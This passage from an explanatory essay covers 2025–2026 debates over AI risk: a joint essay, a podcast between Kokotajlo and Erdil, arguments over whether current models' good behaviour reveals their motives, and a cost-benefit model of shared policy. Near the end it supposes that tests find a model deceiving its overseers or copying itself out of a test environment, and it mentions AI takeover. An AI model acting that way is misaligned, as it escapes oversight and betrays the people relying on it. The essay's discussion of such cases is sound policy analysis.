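- Transparency, audits and incident reporting are worthwhile, and governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
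- It is generally good for useful AI to spread through the economy, but a company or government secretly using AI to build ever better AI would be bad.

The first point did the most to clarify the dispute. The two sides largely agreed about what AI would be like before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would be a different matter if it came soon, although the titles of their works suggest a disagreement about what kind of thing AI is. They disagreed mainly about when strong AGI would come and how suddenly, which is still a big disagreement but one that events can settle.

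They also still disagreed about strong measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had opposed restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers because this would concentrate power, and preferred to make society better at withstanding misuse. People who expect superintelligence within a few years are more likely to think that society won't have time to adapt.

A joint essay makes the two sides look closer than they are, because the authors can leave out anything they can't agree on. It also involves only people willing to write with their opponents. These authors didn't record their forecasts before and after working together, so the essay can't show whether anyone's views changed. It is of practical use to legislators, who can support the measures on the shared list without first deciding whose forecast is right.

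### The conversation that Patel expected to be a debate

On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that he had expected a debate but that the two "ended up agreeing on a lot more than I expected". His audience was members of the public who listen to long interviews about AI. The conversation had a host, and Patel reports no vote or winner.

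Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed most about the chance that, before 2029, AI would improve so fast that it became more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought the gap was not huge, and that either figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan. They also agreed that if a global treaty is necessary, the United States should stop antagonising China.

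The gap was small by the standards of this debate. Kokotajlo's odds were at least four times Erdil's, since a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4 and a 50% chance means even odds. In the 2023 collaboration, the final medians for existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%, so one group's odds were about 200 times the other's. The two questions are different, but the comparison suggests that Patel's guests agreed partly because they had started out fairly close.

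Their forecasts for everything after that were much further apart. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation of work was 2040, and for 2027 he expected AI that could beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone can check the 2027 predictions within about a year, which is the kind of test Pinker had asked for.

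Erdil had been much harsher a year earlier. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "more theology than science". They complained that it relied on parables and offered no theory that anyone could test on present models. They also argued that AI systems show little sign of hidden hostility, and compared suspecting it without evidence to suspecting a colleague of poisoning the homemade cookies they bring to the office. In their view, people can make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe, by finding faults and fixing them in the next version.

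The friendlier format may not explain the friendlier tone, because Erdil was also talking to a different opponent, after a year of rapid progress in AI, and mostly about timing. The disagreement over the earlier essay's subject remained. Patel describes another crux, which is how well future AIs that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. This returns to the cookie argument, in which Barnett and colleagues take good behaviour as evidence of good motives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained the models to behave well, so good behaviour is weak evidence of what a much more powerful system would do.

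Kokotajlo took part in the joint essay, this conversation, and the exercise in which he and Dean Ball argued each other's case, so some of the agreement may come from his own willingness to look for it. Private discussion may also change people's views. Hanania wrote that his conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his "quite a bit", though he was already writing sceptically about the danger when Pinker's emails began.

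### The same policy from different forecasts

People with different forecasts of the danger from AI can still support the same policy, as long as each thinks the danger is great enough to justify it.

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L. Someone who puts the chance of that catastrophe at p should support the measure if p × r × L is greater than C, or in other words if:

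p > C / (r × L)

In this invented example, the catastrophe would cost 1,000,000 units.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests | 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| A halt to development | 50,000 | 50% | 10% |

Someone who puts the risk at 25% should support both measures, while someone who puts it at 1% should support the tests but oppose the halt. Resolving their disagreement about the risk could therefore change a vote on the halt but not on the tests. This fits the exchanges of 2025 and 2026, in which the two sides agreed most easily on low-burden measures such as transparency and safeguards, and least on bans and pauses.

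People can also support a measure for reasons unrelated to extinction. If the tests in the example prevented 60 units' worth of fraud, even someone who put the chance of catastrophe at zero would have reason to support them. Pinker can want regulation for reasons like this while Alexander wants it mainly to prevent a takeover. Their coalition would last as long as the law served both purposes, and could split over an amendment that dropped one.

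Measures that produce information have another advantage, because each side can expect the results to prove it right. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology expects audits and incident reports to show ordinary faults that companies can fix. Someone who expects an AI takeover thinks they will show early signs of one. Both therefore have a reason to want the findings published.

Sharing a forecast doesn't guarantee agreement on policy either. Mowshowitz and Alexander both take the risk of extinction very seriously and support advocacy for a global pause, but in November 2026 they quarrelled over campaigners who raise awareness and concentrate on getting individual developers to stop unilaterally. Alexander thought this was the wrong main strategy. Mowshowitz called his case "deeply confused", while admitting that the practical differences were smaller than they might seem. They disagreed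 about what a campaign would achieve, which can't be worked out from an estimate of the danger.

Agreeing on tests or audits may also only postpone a dispute. If a test found that a model could deceive its overseers, the person at 25% might want to stop all work on such models, while the person at 1% might want the developer to fix the fault and carry on. To get further, the two sides would have to agree in advance which results should lead to which action. They could agree, for instance, that a developer must withdraw a model that copies itself out of a test environment, and may release it again only after an outside body has repeated the test. A sceptic who thinks the rule will never apply gives up little by accepting it.
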